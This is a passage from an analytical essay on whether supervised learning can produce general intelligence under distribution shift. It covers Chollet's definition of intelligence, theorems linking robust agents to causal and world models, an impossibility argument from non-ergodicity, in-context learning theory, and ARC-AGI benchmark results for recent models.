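RL removes only part of the distribution shift. In the formula for the expected reward $J$, the model generates the answers $y$, but the problems $x$ still come from $D$, a collection that someone assembled. Hou and colleagues used 17,391 maths problems. On-policy training removes the mismatch between the recorded answers and the model's own, but not the mismatch between the training problems and those people will later bring.

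The need for a reward narrows the range of problems further. A program can check whether four cards make 24, but no program can quickly establish whether a treatment plan or a new law is a good one. Even in maths, a checker that looks only at the final number gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound argument.

Researchers also disagree about how far RL can extend a model's existing abilities. Hou and colleagues cite one group that found RL only made a model more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve, and another that found a model developed new strategies after much longer training. They also cite reports that random rewards can improve reasoning under some conditions, and in those cases the improvement cannot have come from information in the reward.

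Silver and Sutton would answer that the tasks and rewards should come from the world instead of a prepared collection. The kind of agent they describe would keep training on whatever it encountered, so its training distribution would change with its circumstances. It would still have had no practice with anything it had not yet encountered.

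## How much unfamiliarity a general intelligence must handle

People also often cope with situations they have never practised. This makes it plausible that a general intelligence must give good answers outside its training distribution, which is the fourth premise. How strict this requirement is depends on how unfamiliar the situations may be and on what counts as a good answer.

### Degrees of generalisation

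François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, ranked systems by how far new cases may differ from earlier ones. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives these levels:

| Generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that hold no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases from a known distribution, after many examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
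| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide group of related tasks | A household robot that can enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, who evolved to survive in the wild and can learn the piano or linear algebra |

The guarantee of supervised learning covers only local generalisation. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

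A case can be new to a system even if its developers foresaw it and built in a rule for it. Chollet therefore proposes a harder test that uses cases neither the system nor its developers have encountered. People pass the equivalent test when they drive cars or write software, because evolution could not have prepared the brain for either.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that high skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copy the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be helpless in a different game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years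 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its experience, the difficulty of the generalisation and the range of tasks. If two learners start with similar knowledge and practise an unfamiliar task for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

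In Chollet's formal version, a learner produces a "skill program" for each task. For a neural network, the training procedure is the learner, and the trained network is only the skill program. He adds that a realistic test would involve the whole learner, which would keep adapting during the test. On this view, a general intelligence may fail to solve an unfamiliar problem at first, as long as it can learn to solve it from little experience.

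*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. The fourth premise requires only that a system unable to learn new skills is not general, whatever else intelligence involves.

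### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook the many tasks they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

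Chollet had already called human cognition general only in a limited sense. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule of going to the farthest point next. He compares the mind with the body, which can climb Everest and swim the Channel but would not survive in most of the universe.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report his view that brains are "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

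Neither standard is much use for testing the premise. Hassabis's condition is too lenient, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could run every possible learning program and would therefore count as general. Counting all possible functions is too strict, because no physical system could represent most of them, and nobody needs one to. Writing down an arbitrary yes or no for every combination of just 300 binary features would take $2^{300}$ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

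The chess example concerns how well people perform, while generality concerns how many different things they can learn. Carlsen could learn to drive a lorry, unlike the program that beats him at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of tasks. In place of general AI, they propose aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. It would have to handle at least as much unfamiliarity as a person does, so the fourth premise still applies if the word "general" is dropped.

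### Naming the tasks

Majumdar (2026) makes a more formal objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks, a way to score performance, and the resources the system may use. The proof takes an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent can pass as general if the distribution contains only the first task, but it fails if the distribution contains only the second. In Majumdar's view, calling a system "human-level" does not make the claim definite either, because people differ widely and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks for the comparison.

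The proof is short because it would work for almost any quality that depends on circumstances. Physical fitness also varies with the sport, but coaches still find the term useful once they specify the sport.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as general. The proof adds tasks that the system fails, and it works only if the system's total failure rate then exceeds the rate the definition allows. An arbitrarily small change is therefore enough only for a system already at that limit. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks. A system that fails on 4% stops counting as general if tasks it cannot do replace about 1% of the old mixture, but for a system that fails on 0.1%, they must replace about 4.9%.

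If "general" meant doing well on average over a named distribution, and developers could sample from that distribution, the ordinary guarantee for supervised learning would apply. The fourth premise of the argument from distribution shift would then require only what that guarantee covers, and the only difficulty would be getting the right sample. This difficulty is serious for human tasks, because some of them do not exist yet. In 1980, for example, nobody could have collected examples of a web designer's work.

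### What human breadth still demands

If human breadth is enough, a machine has to handle the range of tasks that people handle, including some that neither it nor its developers foresaw. It must do so about as reliably as a competent person and after a similar amount of experience. That removes the fourth premise's most extreme demands, that a machine be right on every possible input, as exact learning requires, or cope with the arbitrary worlds of the no-free-lunch theorem. A system could meet this standard by asking questions or practising before it commits to an answer.

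This version is easier to defend, but it also leaves supporters of supervised learning more ways to respond. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants have innate expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and space, such as that an object continues to exist and moves as a connected whole. A learner with these expectations may be able to answer a question from data that would be insufficient for a learner without them, so a fair comparison between people and machines must give the machine similar starting knowledge.

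### Coping with many shifts takes a causal model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what an agent must have learned if it can cope with unfamiliar conditions. The earlier one is about causal models, which describe what influences what. A causal model predicts the effects of an intervention, whereas a record of past cases shows only what tended to occur together.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have an infection. Of these, 80% have a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients. Among patients without a fever, about 5% are infected. Now a ward gives everyone a drug that removes fever and does nothing else. Infection causes fever, not the reverse, so 20% of these patients are still infected. A model that has learned only the pattern in the records would estimate 5%. That estimate would be right if fever caused infection, which could have produced exactly the same records.

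Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be. The shifts in the theorem are interventions, such as forcing a variable to a value, adding a fixed amount to it, or choosing at random between several such changes. The theorem assumes the agent knows which shift has occurred. Coping with unannounced shifts requires at least as much knowledge.

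The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient is infected and earns one point for being right. With probability $p$ an intervention has made the patient free of infection, and otherwise the patient has received a drug that leaves an unknown fraction $q$ of patients infected. The chance of infection is $(1-p)q$, so a perfect agent stops betting on "infected" when this falls to one half. If it switches at $p = 0.375$, then

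$$q = \frac{0.5}{1-0.375} = 0.8.$$

The switching point reveals the drug's effect. An agent that may fall up to 0.05 points short of the best expected score could switch slightly too early or too late, so the same switching point shows only that $q$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, which is true of diagnosis or spam filtering but not of driving. It also assumes that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, which is more change than any doctor faces. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a smaller set of shifts to need only part of the causal model. The theorem does not cover shifts that introduce new variables or that come from a biased selection of cases.

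### Reaching distant goals takes a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings. A world model here gives the probability of each next state after each action. The agent receives multi-step goals, sometimes with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

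Suppose that, for every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action has a given result half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle goals of 101 steps must encode that probability to within 7.5 percentage points. For goals of 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 2.4 points. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of 1,001 steps must encode the probability to within about 7 points.

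The method again offers the agent choices between goals. For a robot, one goal might require a door to open on at most 70 of 100 pushes, and the other might require it to open on more than 70. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so an observer can estimate how often the door opens by varying the number 70 and seeing where the choice changes.

Agents that optimize only for the next step do not need such a model. They have to pick the action most likely to work, but they can do that without estimating how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

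The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with probabilities that never change. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The result shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

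### What the theorems imply about fixed data

Both theorems hold however the agent learned, so they do not rule out learning from a fixed dataset. In the experiment with 20 states, the agents learned from recordings of random actions, which was enough because random actions can explore such a small world thoroughly. Richens and Everitt also cite a study of a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

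A fixed dataset is not enough if it does not determine the required model. In the fever example, another million records of the same kind would not establish the direction of cause. Records from a ward that had tried the drug could establish it, and so could a justified assumption about how infections work. Richens and Everitt also point out that unlabelled cases from the new setting can sometimes identify the direction. A web dataset is better than plain hospital records in this respect because it includes reports of experiments, but it covers only interventions that somebody has tried and described.

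Richens and colleagues expect that agents will have to do some of their learning during deployment, because the real world is too open and unpredictable for anyone to learn an accurate model of all of it beforehand from limited data. Without an accurate model, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks, so it has to act, observe the results and improve its model. The speed at which it can interact with the world then limits how fast it learns. This expectation rests on that judgement about the world as well as on the theorem, which does not prove it alone.

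According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals under the old ones. An agent can plan perfectly for new goals in an unchanged world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this to cope with interventions on those events.

### The argument from non-ergodic systems

Further learning would not help if the world had no stable workings to learn. In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith based their claim that general AI is impossible on non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic when the average along one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories, so what one observer sees may depend on where that observer started and what has happened since.

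They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so if many players each start with £1, their average wealth after 100 rounds should be about £131, with a few enormous winners accounting for the high average. A typical player, with 50 gains and 50 losses, would have about half a penny, because a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9.

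Their argument for impossibility has these steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model of a system, no computer can reproduce its behaviour.
2. Human intelligence and its environment are complex systems, and these are non-ergodic.
3. Data from a non-ergodic process never match the cases that a model will meet later.
4. Without this match, good results in training and testing give no assurance about later performance, so training cannot supply an adequate model.
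5. People cannot write down an adequate model themselves either.

They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith answer several published objections. One relies on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that these theorems do not show that training will find the right network, and that complex systems have no fixed function to approximate. Another objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle simulate it. They agree that the mind is physical but reply that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. They also regard benchmark scores as poor evidence of general ability, because test questions leak into training data and some tests are badly built. They concede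 that a flawed test does not show that the ability is absent.

### Testing the impossibility argument

The remaining objections come from analysis of the argument, not from published replies. Non-ergodicity does not by itself prevent learning. In the gamble, a player's wealth never settles into a stable distribution, but the rule that changes it stays the same. Someone with records of a few thousand rounds could estimate the two multipliers and their odds, and the estimates would still work for a player richer than anyone in the records, even though the distribution of inputs has changed. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems because those systems lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on that absence, which they would have to establish separately.

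Real complex systems have some patterns. No two patients are alike, but what a doctor learns from one often helps with the next. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they include language models because their syntax is mostly correct. But they argue that intelligence needs more than a partial model. People's own knowledge of the world is also partial, so it is unclear why a machine as general as a person would need a complete model.

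They also treat modelling a human as the same problem as doing what a human can do. To support this, they point out that brain disease and drugs impair intelligence, and infer that intelligence needs the whole system. Their evidence shows that damage harms a brain, but not that a system built differently would need the same parts.

People also learn from a finite past that differs from the future, so if this difference made adequate learning impossible, it would rule out human intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". Chollet's account suggests that people are prepared, since they bring innate expectations and years of experience to a new situation. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the brain does not work by running a mathematical model, but they would then have to explain why evolution could produce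 such a system without a model of it but a training procedure could not.

Landgrebe and Smith's formulas also describe a model that learns once, from a single distribution. They say they are confident that learning systems will not stay reliable under sustained shift, but their formal argument does not cover systems that keep learning, which can replace outdated data and correct their own mistakes.

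A weaker version of their point matches the conclusion of Richens and colleagues that any agent, natural or artificial, can generalise only as far as it can learn how the world works. Where nothing stable exists to learn, we should not expect people or machines to plan well. But people complete long projects, such as building a bridge, which suggests that much of the world can be learned well enough from finite experience. This is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes a far simpler world than the real one.

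### Whether the learning problem is intractable

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, might also support a strong conclusion. Suppose a learner receives samples of human behavior in various situations and must find a program that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance. One could try to prove that no practical method solves this problem in general, because the computation required grows too fast as the situations become more complex.

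Such a proof would depend on its assumptions about the data. If it let the situations and behaviour follow almost any distribution, it would have little bearing on real human behaviour, which has a particular structure. Learning to label photographs would also look intractable if the labels could follow any pattern, yet neural networks routinely learn to classify ImageNet photographs. A problem can be intractable in its hardest cases but manageable in the cases that occur in practice. A convincing proof would therefore have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

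## Whether a model trained once can adapt to new tasks

Training fixes a model's parameters, but the model's behaviour also depends on its input, which can contain examples, instructions or the results of earlier attempts. Contrary to the argument from distribution shift, a model can therefore use more than its training data when a case is unfamiliar. For example, the Sokoban models of Lin and colleagues could follow unfamiliar command words after training in which the command words varied.

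*In-context learning* means picking up a task from the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. If training on enough varied tasks makes a model good at this, developers don't have to foresee every task, because the prompt can supply information missing from the training data.

### Fitting a line from the prompt

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, treat in-context learning as supervised learning in which each training example is a whole task. The input is several solved cases from one task plus an unsolved case, and the target is the answer to the unsolved one. Tasks come from a distribution $\pi$ during training and from a distribution $\mu$, which may differ from $\pi$, afterward. The tabular models that Loza and colleagues tested also take labelled rows as part of their input.

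Suppose every task is a line through the origin, $y = ax$, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each task has its own slope $a$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and asks for $y$ when $x = 4$. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error averages over all possible slopes, weighted by how probable the two pairs make each one. For this distribution of tasks, it works out as

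$$\hat y = x\cdot\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = 4\cdot\frac{15}{6} = 10.$$

A line through the two pairs would give 12. The prediction is lower because slopes near 0 were much more common in training, and two noisy pairs are weak evidence against them. If the prompt contained each pair ten times, the prediction would rise to about 11.8.

A network that has learned this formula works out the slope from each prompt, using the same parameters every time, rather than storing any slopes. Slopes above 3 occur in only about one training task in 740, but the formula also works for them, given enough pairs.

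Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer, trained on enough tasks, comes as close as desired to the ideal predictor for its training tasks. Harder tasks need more examples in the prompt. In one of their illustrations, the rule multiplies the alphabet position of a word's first letter by the number of letters in the word, then adds 1, so "Cat" becomes 10 (3 × 3 + 1). Language models typically need more than two examples to find this rule, but two are enough for them to match a branch of a subject to that subject.

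### New tasks inside and outside the support

The same paper gives a bound on the error when the mixture of tasks changes. With slightly simplified notation, the expected squared error beyond what someone who knew each task exactly would make is at most

$$4R\sqrt{\left(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\right)\varepsilon} \;+\; 2B.$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the right answers, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the transformer falls short of the ideal predictor on training tasks. $B$ is the ideal predictor's own error on the new tasks, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The shift enters only through $\chi^2$, a measure of how far the mixture has moved. For a finite list of task types with shares $\pi_k$ in training and $\mu_k$ afterwards,

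$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1 = \sum_k \frac{\mu_k^2}{\pi_k}.$$

If one type of task makes up 2% of training and 40% of later use, like the Portuguese mail in the earlier example, the sum is about 8.4. Without a shift it would be 1, so the shift multiplies the first term of the bound by the square root of 8.4, or about 2.9. A bigger network and more training tasks can offset this increase by reducing $\varepsilon$. In the paper's simulations, the error under a shift of this kind stayed close to the error without one.

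If training includes no tasks of the new type, their share is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The i.i.d. assumption now applies to whole tasks rather than single cases, but a gap in the training distribution's support is just as serious.

Suppose all training slopes lie between 0 and 1 and there is no noise. A network could learn to find the slope by dividing $y$ by $x$, or it could learn to do this and then replace any result above 1 with 1. Both procedures are right on every training task, but they can give different predictions outside the support. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which have a slope of 3, the first predicts 12 at $x = 4$ and the second predicts 4.

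In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of solution transformers learn. They trained transformers on linear functions of several variables and limited the directions in which the functions could slope. Transformers trained on a narrow range of directions could learn new functions from the prompt only within that range. Transformers trained on a wide enough range could learn linear functions sloping in any direction, including directions absent from training.

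This is good evidence for the objection, because training on varied tasks let the model succeed on tasks outside the training support. But the new tasks were still linear functions, and a nonlinear function would have been new in a different way. The experiment also doesn't show how much variety a model would need to handle the tasks people face.

### Training and reasoning at test time

A model can adapt further if it gets some extra training on the new task. The best-known tests of this use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the single rule that turns the left grid of every pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid.

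For example, one pair might show three red bars, with the longest, on the left, turning blue. In another pair, the longest bar is on the right and turns blue. "Colour the longest bar" fits both pairs, while "colour the leftmost bar" fits only the first. The task requires roughly the knowledge a small child has, such as how to count and recognise objects, but the particular rule is new.

In test-time training, a program turns a puzzle's own examples into a small training set. It can hide the answer to one pair and use the other pairs as examples, then make more training data by rotating the grids or swapping colours. Gradient descent then adjusts a copy of the model for that one puzzle. In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up Jack Cole's model, which had scored 35% on ARC with only 240 million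 parameters. Chollet replied that such a model would get 1% or 2% without test-time training.

Every step of this training is supervised, because each grid has a target. But the data come from the new task, so the dataset is not fixed in advance. Cole's success therefore supports both supervised learning as a method and the claim that a fixed dataset is not enough. Unlike a child attempting a first puzzle, the model had already practised on millions of artificial ARC puzzles.

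Extended reasoning does not change the model's parameters. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. On the puzzle with the bars, it could write down the rule about the leftmost bar, find that the rule fails on the second pair, and try another. The more it writes, the more possibilities it can check. This works better when the prompt contains examples that the model can test its guesses against.

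### A store of memorised programs

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a much less favourable account of in-context learning. It describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which can store information but cannot change after training. According to the book, a language model has memorised millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works like an address that retrieves one of them. On this account, the model cannot solve even a simple problem if the training data contains no close equivalent.

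In one of the book's examples, ChatGPT was asked in its first months whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers was heavier, and it answered that they weighed the same. The web contains many copies of the trick question in which both weights are one kilo, and the model had repeated the usual answer. Developers later corrected this failure, but Chollet regards such corrections as endless because new failures keep appearing.

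Examples like this show that a model sometimes retrieves an answer when it should work one out, but they don't show that it can only retrieve. The network that fits lines also applies a stored program, which it learned in training, yet that program can handle new lines and gives good answers for infinitely many slopes.

In the interview, Chollet drew a more useful distinction, between filling new values into a remembered template and building a new program from parts of old ones. Patel had quoted a school problem about a class of 30 in which a fifth of the students are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age. Chollet said a memorised template was enough for such problems. He accepted that building a new program also requires memory, because the model has to remember the parts. The disagreement is therefore about how new a combination a model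 can produce, which can be tested.

Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. A high ARC score would not be enough by itself, because a developer could get one by training on millions of similar puzzles.

Patel asked why the task had to be new at all. He suggested that language models train on so much text that nearly everything people do may be in distribution for them, even if it is unfamiliar to any one person. If so, they could do what people do without adapting to anything new. Chollet answered that the set of possible tasks is infinite, so even millions of training tasks cover zero percent of it, and that the world changes every day. He added that if the world never changed, evolution could have given people fixed behaviours, as it did many insects, and they would not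 have needed intelligence.

The point about infinity is weak, since training on a finite number of lines can prepare a network for infinitely many others. The point about change is a better reply, because training data can't include tasks that don't exist yet. But many future tasks will combine familiar parts. Patel also cited a test in which Google's Gemini 1.5 was given a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and could then translate into it. According to Patel, the model could already translate between other languages, but this one was new to it. A model that can handle only this limited kind of novelty could still do a lot of useful work.

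### New combinations of familiar steps

Outsiders rarely know what a large language model's training data contained, so they can't easily test whether the model can combine familiar steps in a new way. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data.

The tasks changed short strings of letters. One operation shifted each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, so a distance of 13 turns "ABCD" into "NOPQ". Another rotated the string, for example turning "NOPQ" into "OPQN". The training data included the intermediate steps as well as the final answers, much like the worked solutions for larger models.

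The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they trained on. They almost always failed when a test combined the operations in ways absent from the training data. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the written-out steps reproduce patterns from the training data, and that apparent reasoning breaks down outside the training distribution.

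The experiment shows that writing out steps does not by itself prevent failure, but it is doubtful that its conclusion applies to large language models, because these networks were tiny and had trained on only a handful of tasks. A network is unlikely to learn two operations as separate parts if its training never required combining them in different orders. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers began to generalise only when their training tasks were varied enough, so failure after narrow training is to be expected. The same failure would be stronger evidence if it persisted as the number of operations and combinations in training grew.

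Zhao and colleagues trained their models entirely by supervised learning, so their result is directly relevant to the argument from distribution shift, even though it comes from a toy setting. The leading systems, which add reinforcement learning and much more computation at test time, have done far better on new problems.

### From puzzles to games without instructions

In the first public ARC competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, using a brute-force search through possible programs. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 97.5% on that version, ARC-AGI-1. It also scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of half a minute. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests, and Chollet co-founded it.)

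Those scores don't settle whether Chollet's condition is met, because the puzzle format had been public since 2019 and developers had plenty of time to create similar puzzles for training. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead uses small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize scores models on games that it keeps off its public site. The score depends on which levels a model completes and how many actions it takes, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model finished half the games.

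People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading models at first scored below 1%. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the launch results with 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised its scores in April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the record again in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a game). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

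| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

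The same model produced both columns, so the gap between them comes from how much of its earlier reasoning it could remember. A player who works out what a lever does and then loses the explanation has to work it out again. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although no reasoning did better than a little. When earlier reasoning was preserved, the effort setting hardly mattered.

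OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A low score can therefore reflect the memory a model is given as well as its ability to learn.

### How efficiently Astra learned

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need much more exploration than people even when the models succeeded.

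Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. One note listed, in order, the lengths to which two mechanisms should extend or retract. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

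This looks very much like assembling a new program on the spot, which Chollet had said language models could not do. The parts were no doubt familiar, since maze-solving programs are common on the web, but Chollet allowed for that. ARC Prize cautions that the test with code measures the model and its tools together, and that the people in its study had no such tools. The main scores do not depend on that test.

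The comparison with people also leaves out prior knowledge and practice, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account. It is based on the number of actions a player takes inside a game. A person might have played a few dozen video games, while Astra may have trained on a great many small puzzle games, which outsiders cannot check. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but not from practising on similar games.

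Patel's question therefore remains open even at 99.9%. Either Astra can adapt to games that are new to it, or its training covered this kind of game so well that the hidden ones were in distribution. In practice the difference is smaller than it seems, because even in the second case Astra had to discover each game's rules by playing. But the two possibilities would lead to different results on a test unlike anything its developers anticipated.

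### Commercial video games

Games sold in ordinary shops would be a broader test. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI is still poor at learning them. They wrote that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their argument.

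They accept that RL has produced programs that beat the best human players at particular games, but object that each program is good at only one game and that even small changes to the game's design can defeat it. The programs also learn slowly. One kind, which gets rewards for exploring, may need four million keyboard presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play. People usually work out even unfamiliar games in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to people's years of experience with the kinds of objects and ideas that designers put in games to suit human intuition.

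Comparing only hours of play exaggerates the human advantage, because a person who picks up a new game has decades of relevant experience, while the RL program may start with none. The result shows that learning from nothing is slow. It does not show that machines cannot learn new games quickly after broad training, and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, is a partial counterexample to that stronger claim. It uses the Gemini language model to reason about three-dimensional games, including some on which it had not trained.

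After Astra's results, "almost certain failure" is no longer an accurate general description of how language models do on unseen games. But ARC's games are small grids with a limited set of actions, while many commercial games involve fast movement, long stories and unstated goals. Success at a famous game is also poor evidence of adaptation. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but complete guides to that game have been online for about two decades.

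Togelius and colleagues proposed a stricter test in which one system would have to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person needs, without having trained on any of them. They thought nobody was close to passing it or seriously trying to. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because descriptions and videos of popular games are widely available online. New releases would be better.

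### What adapts, and what trained it to

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Outside such games, an action's effect may vary, and it may be unclear what counts as success. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test of general intelligence is widely accepted, so even a perfect score would not settle whether Astra has it.

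The scores are strong evidence against the idea that a model with fixed parameters cannot deal with anything new. Astra's parameters did not change during the games, yet it worked out rules that nobody had told it. Anyone who defends a general barrier now has to name a kind of novelty, other than simple puzzles or small games, that such a model cannot handle.

They are much weaker evidence that supervised learning is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of work on pre-training, RL and alignment. Astra also chose its own actions during a game and learned from the results, so it got the information it needed from the game. This is consistent with the argument from distribution shift, on which the information must come from the game when the training data lack it. The fixed dataset may have supplied the parts from which Astra built its models of the games,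 while RL may have taught it to explore, check its guesses and start again.

In-context learning by itself doesn't require RL, as the networks that fit lines show. Next-word prediction on a large enough dataset might also teach a model to explore an unfamiliar game efficiently, since the web contains many accounts of people doing so. To find out, researchers would have to give the same games and memory to a model with Astra's pre-training and no RL.

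## Where supervised learning remains useful

Most supervised models never face an unfamiliar game. They sort mail, read scans or forecast rain, and for many of them a gap between training and deployment does little harm. Suppose a shift adds $\Delta$ to a model's error rate, the model makes $n$ decisions before anyone corrects it, and each uncaught mistake costs $c$ on average. The shift then costs about

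$$n \times \Delta \times c.$$

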